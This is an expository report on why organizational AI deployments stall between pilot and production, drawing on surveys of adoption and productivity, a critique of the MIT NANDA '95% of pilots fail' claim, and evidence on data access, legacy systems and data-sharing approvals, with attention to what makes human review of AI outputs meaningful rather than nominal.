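# Why organizational AI deployments stall, and what that means for human oversight

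## What counts as a stalled deployment and as a meaningful human check

An organization deploys an AI system, usually one built by someone else, when it puts the system to work on its own cases, such as insurance claims, medical scans, benefit applications or software changes. In many deployments, the organization buys or tries a system and the trial goes reasonably well, but the work carries on much as before.

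Human oversight of AI, which laws and policies increasingly require, means having people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides oversight of a running system into monitoring it for failures, unsafe behaviour or biased outcomes, and intervening, for instance by overwriting a decision or changing an input.

This report covers stalled deployments and human oversight together because whatever slows a deployment often also puts a person in front of the machine's output. A clerk who retypes figures from one database into another costs the company money, but she may also be the only person who notices when a figure makes no sense. Friction is anything that makes deployment slower or more expensive, whether intended, like a required sign-off, or unintended, like a badly connected database.

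### An insurance claim from pilot to production

Suppose a home insurer wants an AI system to draft decisions on small claims. A policyholder reports that a power cut spoiled the food in her freezer. At present, a claims handler checks that the policy covers spoiled food, confirms the power cut, looks for signs of fraud, works out a sum, and then pays or refuses. The AI system would do everything up to the last step.

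A real system of this kind has handled spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars in Australia since July 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the German insurance group divided the work among seven AI agents (AI systems that carry out several steps and use tools to complete a task). One agent plans, one guards data security, three check the cover, the weather and the signs of fraud, and one computes the payout. The last agent summarizes the others' decisions for a human, who makes the payment decision. This final review comes less than five minutes after the customer files the claim, and claims that used to take several days now close within a day.

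An insurer would begin with a pilot, a limited trial outside its routine operations. It might run the system on a few hundred old claims and ask handlers to compare the drafts with their original decisions, without sending any letters to customers. Production is routine use on live cases, with real consequences. There are at least four points between pilot and production where the project can stop.

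Data is the usual place to start. The pilot runs on old claims that somebody exported into a folder, but the production system has to read live policy records, which may sit in several databases controlled by different teams. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that helps independent insurance agents look up policies, lists "fragmented and difficult-to-access internal data sources" among the problems its developers still have to reduce.

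A deployment also needs security and legal approval. Someone has to decide whether customers' details may leave the company's own computers, and who is responsible for a wrong refusal. When EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers about generative AI, they named data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a lack of skilled staff as the main hurdles. Limiting what the system does can make approval easier. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) presents a model that runs locally and only drafts a summary of the corrective action for a claim. Its designers chose that scope to fit the rules by which insurers govern their actuarial models.

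A project can clear both hurdles and still fail at process change. A draft saves the handler no work if she still opens every database and repeats every step. The insurer has to decide which steps she drops and who takes the claims that the system cannot handle, but it can run a pilot on old claims without making those decisions. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026), which draws on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, urges organizations to use pilots to learn how workers and machines perform together in a particular place, instead of treating them as validation of a technology. By that standard, a pilot that measures only the accuracy of the drafts leaves out much of what the insurer needs to know.

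Someone still has to review the drafts before they take effect, and that person's hours limit how many can go out. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in pilot or production. They found that people commonly act as final verifiers, with an expert approving what the agent suggests. Software can do some of this checking where correctness can be tested quickly, as when a program compiles and passes its test suite. Most insurance work has no such test. One of the 20 teams runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

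Real projects do not meet these obstacles in a tidy order. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that the company's staff register every AI use case early, then assess compliance, privacy, data quality, security and performance at each stage from design to decommissioning. A project in such a company therefore needs legal approval repeatedly.

### Three meanings of "stall"

If the insurer's project goes nowhere, that can mean quite different things.

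The system may stay a pilot. Handlers test it and the drafts look fine, but it is never used on a live claim. EIOPA found most of the insurers it surveyed still at the proof-of-concept stage, which is a pilot, and took this as a sign of careful roll-out. That may well be right for many of them. But no set date separates a careful pilot from a stalled one, and a survey taken on a single day groups a three-month-old trial with one that everyone lost interest in two years ago.

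Or the insurer may abandon the system, during the pilot or after launch. Abandonment is the easiest kind of stall to count, but it is harder to interpret, because an insurer should drop a system that keeps refusing valid claims.

The remaining possibility is a system in daily use without measurable gain. Every claim passes through it, but claims still take as long and cost as much as before. The handlers may be redoing the work, or nobody may have recorded how long claims used to take. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, only 39% of teams compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. A lack of measurable gain can therefore mean that the system didn't help or that nobody could tell whether it did. The system may also have improved something the company doesn't track. 80% of practitioners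 cited productivity as a reason for building their agent and 12% cited reducing risk, so a claims system that wrongly refused fewer claims at the same speed might look like a failure on the company's dashboard.

The difference matters a great deal for oversight. Errors in a pilot run on old claims reach no customer, but a system that is in use without producing any gain still refuses real claims every day, so it needs as much checking as a profitable one.

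### What a reviewer needs

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person can stop or change an automated output before it takes effect. The payment decision at the end of the Australian system is an example. An audit the following month may be useful, but it happens too late to be a checkpoint.

The phrase "human in the loop" is much looser than this. Allianz lists human-in-the-loop oversight among its AI principles, meaning that designated people monitor the system and can intervene. In its German pet insurance, though, software processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no human involvement, and only cases where the system was uncertain went to experts. For Australia, Allianz names potential rejections as the cases that go to experienced handlers, whereas its earlier description has a person confirming every payout. A reviewer who saw only refusals could correct a wrongful refusal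 but would never see a claim that the system should not have paid. That may be reasonable for small sums, but no one can judge the oversight without knowing its coverage, the share of outputs that a person reviews at all.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person can be a formal part of every decision and still do little more than rubber-stamp it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", in which an arrangement looks human-supervised but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Their perspective article draws together earlier research and doesn't estimate how common the problem is, but it gives a useful list of things to look for: expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection.

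The insurer's handler needs enough expertise to recognize a valid claim without relying on the draft. She also needs enough time for each claim, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organizations set a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. Finally, she needs the evidence itself, meaning the policy, the receipts and the weather record. If she has only another agent's summary, a failed weather lookup may look exactly like a confirmed storm.

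Authority means that a claims handler can change the payout or reverse a refusal, and that she knows where to send a case she cannot settle. Protection means that she is not penalized for objecting. It is easy to forget because descriptions of the software don't mention it. An insurer that ranks its handlers by claims closed per hour penalizes them for every objection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats protection as part of authority, on the view that a reviewer has real authority only if overriding does not harm her career under a throughput metric. That seems right, but separating the two is useful in practice because an organization can grant permission to override quickly and leave the metric unchanged for years.

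Even a well-placed reviewer may find it hard to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a person's capability from the feasibility of acting in a given situation, which depends on things like effort, urgency and the consequences of delay. After a storm, a handler who suspects a fault in the weather check might be entitled to halt the whole batch but still hesitate to keep several thousand customers waiting.

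### Does review change wrong outputs?

All these conditions describe what goes into a review. An organization could meet them all and still let errors through, so there also has to be a test of whether review changes a wrong draft before the customer gets the letter.

The number of corrections is, by itself, a poor measure of whether a human check is meaningful. A handler who changes one draft in a hundred may be paying little attention or may be reviewing a very good system, and one who changes thirty may be fixing errors or introducing them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says organizations should check rejection and correction rates, the reasons given and the time spent. It warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight unless someone also looks at the cases.

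The count doesn't show how many errors there were to find. Kasneci and Kasneci propose seeding the queue with known errors and measuring how many the reviewers detect. This gives an estimate of the catch rate, the share of actual errors that review detects. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the system's own, which may be subtler.

*EduPanel* (2026), an experiment with an AI judge of teaching videos, shows why planting errors is worth the effort. Experts gave ratings, looked at the AI's outputs, some of which contained planted errors, and could then revise their ratings. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17% of ratings) as when it was wrong (21%). The small gap doesn't prove carelessness, because keeping one's own rating can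 be the correct response to a bad AI output. But it would have been scarcely possible to tell from the revisions alone whether the experts had noticed the errors.

A meaningful check is a human checkpoint whose reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to catch errors, and does catch them at a useful rate. Nominal review is review that an organization records as done but that is unlikely to catch an error. What counts as a useful rate depends on the stakes. Missing half the errors would be a nuisance in freezer claims but indefensible in refusals of cancer treatment.

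### Designed and incidental checks

The final sign-off in the claims system is a designed check, but such checks can also come earlier. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set controls before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result afterwards. An insurer that admits only claims under 500 dollars to the system is setting a control before the agent starts.

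Other chances to catch an error, called incidental checks, exist only because a process is slow or manual. For example, a handler who opens a policy to copy its number might notice that the address is wrong. No procedure mentions this check, and when software starts copying the number, the check disappears without anyone having decided to remove it.

*Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System*, a 2004 case study, describes the effect among computer administrators. Those who ran backups by hand learned what normal messages looked like and could sense that something was off even when no error appeared. Once the backups ran automatically, a fault could go unnoticed until someone tried to recover lost data. But the study also found that the manual job was dull and prone to mistakes, and that automation reduced typing errors. Manual work that provides an incidental check also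 produces errors, and there is no reason to assume that the benefit of the check outweighs them.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends this idea to statistical analysis. A colleague can ask an analyst why she included one variable and left out another, but such choices are much harder to question when a neural network makes them by learning its own representation of the data. The argument is philosophical and does not show how often colleagues actually questioned analysts' choices.

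Organizations can turn an incidental check into a designed one if they notice it in time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of a series of silent failures. The most productive way to find the failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The team made this a weekly half-hour session with no coding allowed, and it continued to find more than the automated checks did. This evidence comes from one system, and the failures studied were ones that tests had missed, which was bound to make the tests look poor.

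More often, the calculation leaves out the incidental check. In *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that ordinary business cases for automation omit tacit knowledge, the judgment people build up through practice and cannot fully write down. They score each role from 0 to 1, with 40% of the weight on how little of its knowledge can be codified, 30% on how irreversible the loss of that knowledge would be and 30% on how critical the role is. If a role scores 0.70 or above, the organization keeps the human. The laboratory chose the weights through internal discussion. In the paper's example, a senior role that requires a lot of expert judgment and in which errors have serious consequences scores about 0.56, so even there tacit knowledge alone would not stop the automation.

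### Two views of friction

The central question is what friction does to human checks, and there are two plausible answers.

One view is that friction preserves human judgment. While databases remain unconnected and lawyers hesitate, people keep handling cases, maintain their skills and run into errors that no designed check would have found. Some friction may be worth adding deliberately. Kasneci and Kasneci regard a certain amount of it as a safety feature where AI outputs shape consequential decisions.

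The other answer is that friction pushes organizations to keep human review in name only. Once software drafts claims in minutes, the handler who reads them is the slowest part of the process, and the managers who paid for the system want to see a return. They may be unable to remove her because a law or company policy requires a human decision, but they can give her more claims per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes having a person in every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that degrades into rubber-stamping under pressure to process more cases.

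Some frictions could preserve human judgment while others make review nominal, even in the same company. If a slow or manual step preserves judgment, removing it should let through errors that people used to catch. If friction makes review nominal, the records should still show a human decision on every claim, but reviewers should spend less and less time on each decision and catch a smaller share of errors.

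## How much AI use reaches production and pays off

Nobody has a reliable count of stalled AI deployments. The large surveys count how many firms use AI, which is easier, and a firm can answer yes because of a pilot, a production system or one employee's chatbot. In some surveys, executives also report whether AI has raised productivity or changed employment. The results depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use or success.

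### The Census figures

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it sends every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. The survey has included questions about AI since September 2023, and in November 2025 the Bureau added a temporary supplement on what firms use AI for. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses to the supplement from about 117,000 businesses.

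Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Most of this use is narrow. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to help with tasks that people still do. Of the firms that replaced tasks with AI, 71% replaced only a small number. Just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

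In these figures, the firms that use AI in one function could include both an insurer with an AI claims system in production and one whose marketing team writes newsletters with a chatbot.

Only about 10% of the businesses responded, but interest in AI probably has little effect on which ones do, because the Bureau's questionnaire also covers prices, demand and staffing. So low a response rate would be a serious worry in a survey about AI alone, since enthusiasts might be more likely to answer.

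The trend over time is harder to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The new question covers AI use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% with the change. A chart that joined the two series would show a boom caused mostly by the new wording.

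The jump also varied by industry. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculated that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. That makes sense if many factories use AI in the office but not on the assembly line. The payments company Ramp welcomed the new wording for this reason in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, arguing that much American work happens in the back office. A Census economist who had worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant restarting the series.

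Since then, use has grown steadily. The consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the Bureau's releases, and its *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. An executive order then led the Bureau to change its wording again and ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's six-survey average had reached about 41% by early October.

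Recent figures give little sign that firms get stuck before they start using AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared how many businesses expected to use AI with how many did so six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses had expected AI use to grow much faster than it did. These are totals, so some firms may have dropped their plans while others started without any. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match later outcomes in their industries, so a firm's plan to use AI shouldn't be treated as a forecast of what AI will do for it.

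### Why adoption estimates run from 18% to 78%

Allen compares the Census figure for the end of 2025 with figures from two surveys. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce.

He attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Those large firms make up 2% of Census responses and 27% of executive survey responses. The Census figure therefore describes the typical business, while the executive survey comes closer to describing the typical employee's workplace.

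But weighting can't explain the whole gap. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census responses by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests several other possible reasons. People answering the Census may assume the question refers to substantial use, especially if they remember the old wording. About one in ten answer that they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

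If those explanations are right, much of the gap consists of light use that some respondents report and others don't. The survey of individuals is consistent with this, since 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Such light use could easily leave a company's results unchanged even if no deployment had gone wrong.

### What executives report about productivity

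The Atlanta executives also took part in a larger international project. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%.

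A second survey seems to contradict this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, about the effect of AI in 2025 alone. The executives reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8%.

The researchers also calculated productivity in a second way. They asked each executive by what percentage AI had changed the firm's revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. A firm that credits AI with 3% more revenue and no change in staff has a gain of 3%. A firm whose staff work faster has no gain if its revenue and headcount stay the same. The average gain by this measure was 0.6%.

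Much of the apparent conflict between the surveys comes from comparing an average gain with a share of firms. The median gain in the American survey was zero by both measures, so at least half the firms had no gain. On the revenue-based measure, at least three quarters had none. A minority of firms with sizeable gains pulled up the average. Baslandze and colleagues consider the two surveys broadly consistent.

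The two surveys' results still differ, though. At least a quarter of the American finance executives reported a productivity gain of around 3% or more in a single year, whereas only 11% of the executives in the four-country survey reported any effect over three years. National optimism may explain some of the gap, since American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, compared with 1.4% across all four countries. The form of the question may also matter. Baslandze and colleagues offered ranges and used the midpoints, so an executive who vaguely felt that AI had helped a little could choose "1 to 5%" and be recorded as reporting a 3% gain. The mix of firms is a less likely cause, because reweighting the sample to match the American economy barely changed the average.

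The gap between 1.8% and 0.6% is perhaps more informative than the disagreement between surveys, because the same executives answered both sets of questions. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind real improvements in speed and quality. They note that the reported gains for 2025 roughly match the revenue-based gains the executives expect for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. But the executives may instead be overestimating how much AI has helped, and their forecasts for 2026 may be too optimistic for the same reason. Results for 2026 should help separate these explanations. Until then, a firm whose executives see a gain that has not reached revenue could count either as a success or as a case of use without measurable gain.

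AI's effect on employment is less disputed. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census supplement said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

### Individual gains and company results

Many individuals are more enthusiastic about AI than these company figures suggest. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 42% of respondents to a Census household survey in June 2025 reported a productivity boost. That figure isn't directly comparable with the executives' answers, because only about 21% reported that someone in the household used AI as an assistant for work. Many of the 42% must have been thinking of other uses, such as searching for information.

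Managers nevertheless describe the same gap inside companies. Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that almost every company has seen individuals report gains while the organization sees hardly any results. At a dinner Charter hosted for human resources executives, one participant described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved.

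The American employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If each of those hours saved half an hour of other work, the saving would be a little over 2% of a 40-hour week. This is part of why a company whose revenue moves by several percent a year for other reasons may not notice the gain, even though an employee who finishes a tedious report in half the time certainly will.

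The company also has to turn the saved time into something it can sell or a cost it can cut, but that time is often lost in the steps before and after the faster task. Elliott gives the example of software, where AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to build.

Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who concludes from flat revenue per worker and profit margins that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. His data cover the S&P 500 share index apart from seven technology giants. They are consistent with AI having no effect, but also with a small gain that higher costs or weak demand cancelled out. An effect of the size that executives report would probably not be detectable in such broad figures.

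### The claim that 95% of organizations get no return

The best-known figure on stalled AI is far more dramatic: Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that only about 5% of AI pilot programs achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stalled. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes the MIT report as one of two supposed reasons for that week's fall in technology shares.

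The source was *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), which presents preliminary findings from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Fortune's article instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

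Challapally and colleagues open their summary by claiming that 95% of organizations are getting "zero return". The basis for this figure is unclear, because their description of the 5% that supposedly succeed changes from one passage to another.

| 5% of what | What the 5% achieved |
|---|---|
| Integrated AI pilots | Millions of dollars in value |
| Organizations, including those that never ran a pilot | A custom or task-specific tool in production |
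| Custom enterprise AI tools | Production |
| Enterprises | AI tools integrated into workflows at scale |
| AI pilot programs, in Fortune's account | Rapid revenue growth |

Only the figure for organizations comes with a breakdown by stage. According to Challapally and colleagues, 60% of organizations evaluated custom or task-specific tools, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached production. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours points out that going from 20% to 5% means one in four pilots succeeded, and that four fifths of the organizations never ran such a pilot.

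If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks likely, only about ten organizations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%, so even a random sample of this size would be consistent with almost any view of enterprise AI. The sample wasn't random, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organizations willing to discuss their AI difficulties may differ from those that declined.

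The definition of success also differs between the main text and the appendix. Beside the chart of pilots and production, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it counts as successful if it was deployed beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. An insurer whose claims system handled real claims every day but only broke even would fail the first definition and could meet the second. The 95% therefore combines organizations that stalled in any of the three senses with a much larger group that had no AI project that could stall.

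The figure also leaves out the most common kind of AI. Challapally and colleagues found that 40% of organizations had implemented general-purpose chatbots and that workers at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. But they excluded these tools because the tools mainly improve individual productivity, not company profit. That distinction is reasonable and matches the gap described above, but it doesn't justify calling the return zero.

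The researchers also had a stake in the findings. NANDA develops infrastructure that lets AI agents find and work with one another. Challapally and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is that AI tools don't learn or remember, recommend agent systems that do, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will help decide which vendors succeed. Yet their participants rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the top barrier. Wiblin notes that all four researchers work on AI agents in some form, and that the report doesn't disclose this as a conflict of interest. Kahn, who raised the possible incentive within days of the first coverage, saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. The conflict is a reason to look at the data more closely, but the data are too limited to settle much.

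Some critics overreach too. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who read the report several times and couldn't find where the 95% came from. That criticism is sound, but Raynovich's other argument is weaker. He says the figure must be wrong because his firm has collected more than 130 case studies in which companies cite gains from AI. He admits he was looking for successes, so the collection can't show how often companies fail. Wiblin calls a success rate of one in four impressive for the models of 2024, but that rate depends on the same two or three companies, and he concludes that no one can learn much about AI from the study either way.

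### Why consultancy figures count for less

Kahn mentions two older figures for comparison. In 2023 Capgemini, a consultancy, reported that 88% of AI pilots had not reached production. In 2025 S&P Global, a financial data company, reported that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. These figures measure different things, though people often quote such numbers together as if they were a single failure rate. Capgemini's 88% may include pilots that were still running, while S&P Global's 42% covers only abandoned pilots.

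Figures like these are usually published as a single percentage, without the questionnaire, the response rate or the definition of a pilot. The Census Bureau, by contrast, publishes its questions and sampling method, so outsiders could work out that a change of wording had produced most of the jump in late 2025. Consultancies also sell help with the problem they are measuring. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that his firm was getting a lot of new business from companies trying to work out what to do with AI. Consultants see the inside of more companies than most researchers do, so their accounts are useful for ideas about why deployments stall, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

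Data from vendors have a similar weakness. Ramp, a payments company, put AI adoption at 46.6% of businesses in December 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%. Ramp tracks actual spending on AI, which is better than asking people to remember, but its customers may not be typical businesses.

### Causes and checks that the surveys don't measure

The Census and executive surveys are fairly strong evidence that, by early 2026, many firms used AI in a few functions and most of those firms had little measurable gain from it. They are much weaker evidence of why. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms why they had not invested in AI, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% cited an untrained workforce, 36% cited privacy concerns and 11% cited a lack of data. These answers only explain why firms did not start. An insurer that paid for a pilot and then couldn't connect it to its policy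 records would not have been asked the question, because it would count as having invested.

Challapally and colleagues did ask about barriers to expanding pilots, but one barrier, "unwillingness to adopt new tools", could describe a claims handler who distrusts the drafts or a manager who doesn't want to reorganize a team. It could also describe a company that holds back because it fears liability, as Hornby says some do. Researchers would have to follow a project to find out which of these stopped it.

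The surveys are even less informative about oversight. Two thirds of the firms using AI only augment tasks, so a person is still doing the work, but augmentation includes both a handler who pastes a drafted refusal into a letter without reading it and a colleague who checks every draft against the policy. Similarly, if AI has cut so few jobs, most of the people who could catch its errors are still employed, but the surveys don't show how many outputs each of them now has to check, or whether they check any.

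## Data access and permissions

To move an AI system from pilot to production, an insurer has to connect it to the policy database, the claims files and eventually the payment system, and the owner of each can refuse access. The best evidence about making such connections comes from government, because public auditors publish their findings. Much of it concerns British fraud-detection projects, which often use ordinary data matching instead of AI but need similar records and approvals.

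Company surveys make data look like a fairly minor obstacle. Baslandze and colleagues asked American firms why they had not invested in AI, and few cited a lack of data. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks businesses that considered AI but don't use it for their reasons. In 2025, 70% of them cited a lack of expertise and 53% cited data protection, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. These businesses make up only 11% of the EU firms that Eurostat covers, so fewer than 10% of all covered firms cited either reason. The Eurostat survey also excludes the financial sector, including insurers.

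Companies with over 250 employees cited data availability and quality as an obstacle about two thirds as often as missing expertise, and incompatible software slightly less often than data, according to Eurostat figures reported by Euronews (2026). The order is similar in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), which covers euro-area firms that make little or no use of AI.

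Firms mostly learn what state their records are in by trying to use them, so firms that never started deploying AI are unreliable sources on whether their data is ready. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, calls overestimating data readiness "a recurring cause of failure".

### Finding and cleaning the data

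People have to know that data exists before they can use it. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) reports that counter-fraud officials were sometimes unaware of useful data in their own departments. In the UK government's *State of digital government review*, only 27% of survey respondents believed their data infrastructure gave a comprehensive view of their operations. The government is still assembling a single view of its technology and data, according to its *Digital and data infrastructure*.

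The data owner, usually the manager responsible for a database, then has to cooperate, but owners have reasons not to. The UK government review describes agencies that regard their data as proprietary and fear that their reputation will suffer if someone else's use of it produces errors. In extreme cases, an organization that supplied data could not get it back.

Cleaning the data takes longer and involves people who know what the entries mean. "Claim date" may mean the day the freezer failed in one database and the day the customer phoned in another, and an engineer cannot resolve the difference alone. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* require data to be well structured, accurate and complete, lawful to use, and responsibly managed. Many of the counter-fraud teams that spoke to the National Audit Office were still correcting errors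 and formats by hand.

Companies that get AI agents into production have often prepared their data years earlier. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of the football club Tottenham Hotspur, which spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched a support agent for fans. AI may shorten such projects. One company told Lorica it had cut some data preparation from months to days, though he warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

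Cleaning data by hand also gives people a chance to catch errors. A clerk who merges two customer lists might notice that 300 policyholders share a birthday of 1 January 1900, and ask why. Software that replaced those dates with plausible ones would save her a week of tedious work, but it would also hide the problem from the claims handler, because the records would look normal.

### Linking old systems

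Old software is the next obstacle. The British government classes a system as legacy if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it. According to the UK government review, legacy systems make up an estimated 28% or so of the technology in central government organizations, with a range from 10% to 60%. Around 15% of respondents couldn't estimate their share of legacy systems.

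An old system can work well on its own but be hard to connect to others. The British tax authority, HMRC, runs systems written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. These systems need additional software to share data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Many organizations lack a standard way to build such links, so engineers build a separate one for each pair of systems.

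Both the engineers who maintain the old system and whoever holds the budget have to agree to this. Half of the review's respondents said money for replacing legacy systems often goes to something else. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025), from the MPs who scrutinize British public spending, found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems lacked funding for repairs. Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026) describes a report in which the think tank Re:State blames governments of all parties for the same pattern. AI coding tools can translate obsolete code into supported versions, although they tend to help developers less with older code.

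These figures are good evidence that old systems are common and that organizations neglect them, but weaker evidence that they stall AI projects, because none of the figures measures how many projects failed for this reason. Some narrow links to old records have worked very well. The Home Office and the driver licensing agency built one that shows police officers the photo from a driver's licence on a handheld device. Forty-one forces across the country use it, and it has made roadside identity checks up to 66% faster. The link does a single lookup, and the officer still compares the photo with the driver's face.

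### Permission to read

An AI system that is connected to a data source still needs permission to read the data. In Britain, a public body that wants another body's personal data to fight fraud can apply under the Digital Economy Act 2017. According to the National Audit Office, the applicant writes a data protection impact assessment, a security plan, a memorandum of understanding and a business case. A board of central and local government officials reviews these documents, with the data protection regulator observing, and advises a minister. If the minister approves, the two bodies run a pilot. They have to go back to the board and the minister to make the arrangement routine.

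The government's indicative timeline for setting up an agreement is around 20 weeks, but nobody formally monitors whether bodies meet it. Officials told the auditors that negotiations can take months or even years. The officials often didn't know what a data protection officer needed to see, and decisions seemed to depend on how much risk a particular senior official would accept. Of the 28 fraud pilots under the Act, 23 involved HMRC data, mostly through separate agreements with each body, so a small number of people had to do much of the work.

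Four of the 28 pilots had become routine by June 2025. Another 13 concerned one-off spending, such as pandemic support, which nobody would normally expect to continue, and three were still running. Of the 12 that had finished and could have continued, a third did. The auditors didn't establish why the other eight stopped, though some may have stopped because they found little fraud.

Permission is probably only part of the explanation. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that the Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in March 2026 and complained of a "lack of ambition and activity" in deploying new technology. Computer Weekly reports that the MPs also wanted a plan within six months for fixing data sharing under the Act.

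US federal agencies describe similar trouble with AI specifically. Auditors who work for the US Congress questioned officials at 12 agencies for GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Ten agencies thought existing federal policy might not fit generative AI or could obstruct it. Five thought strict data security rules might keep them from researching it in some areas of their work. Three had waited for commercial products to receive the government's security approval for cloud services. These are officials' opinions, and the auditors didn't measure the delays. Meanwhile, the 11 agencies with public inventories listed 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, although 56% of the 282 were still at the idea, purchasing or early development stage.

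A data owner's sign-off is useful for oversight because getting it requires someone to write down what the system is for. A business case under the Digital Economy Act has to state the objective, the types of data and how long the sharing will last, and the board later assesses whether the pilot met its objectives. An insurer's claims team that already had the data might never have stated its purpose so clearly. These statements may still lack detail. The National Audit Office found that the public records of these agreements didn't always contain enough for a reader to understand what data the bodies were sharing.

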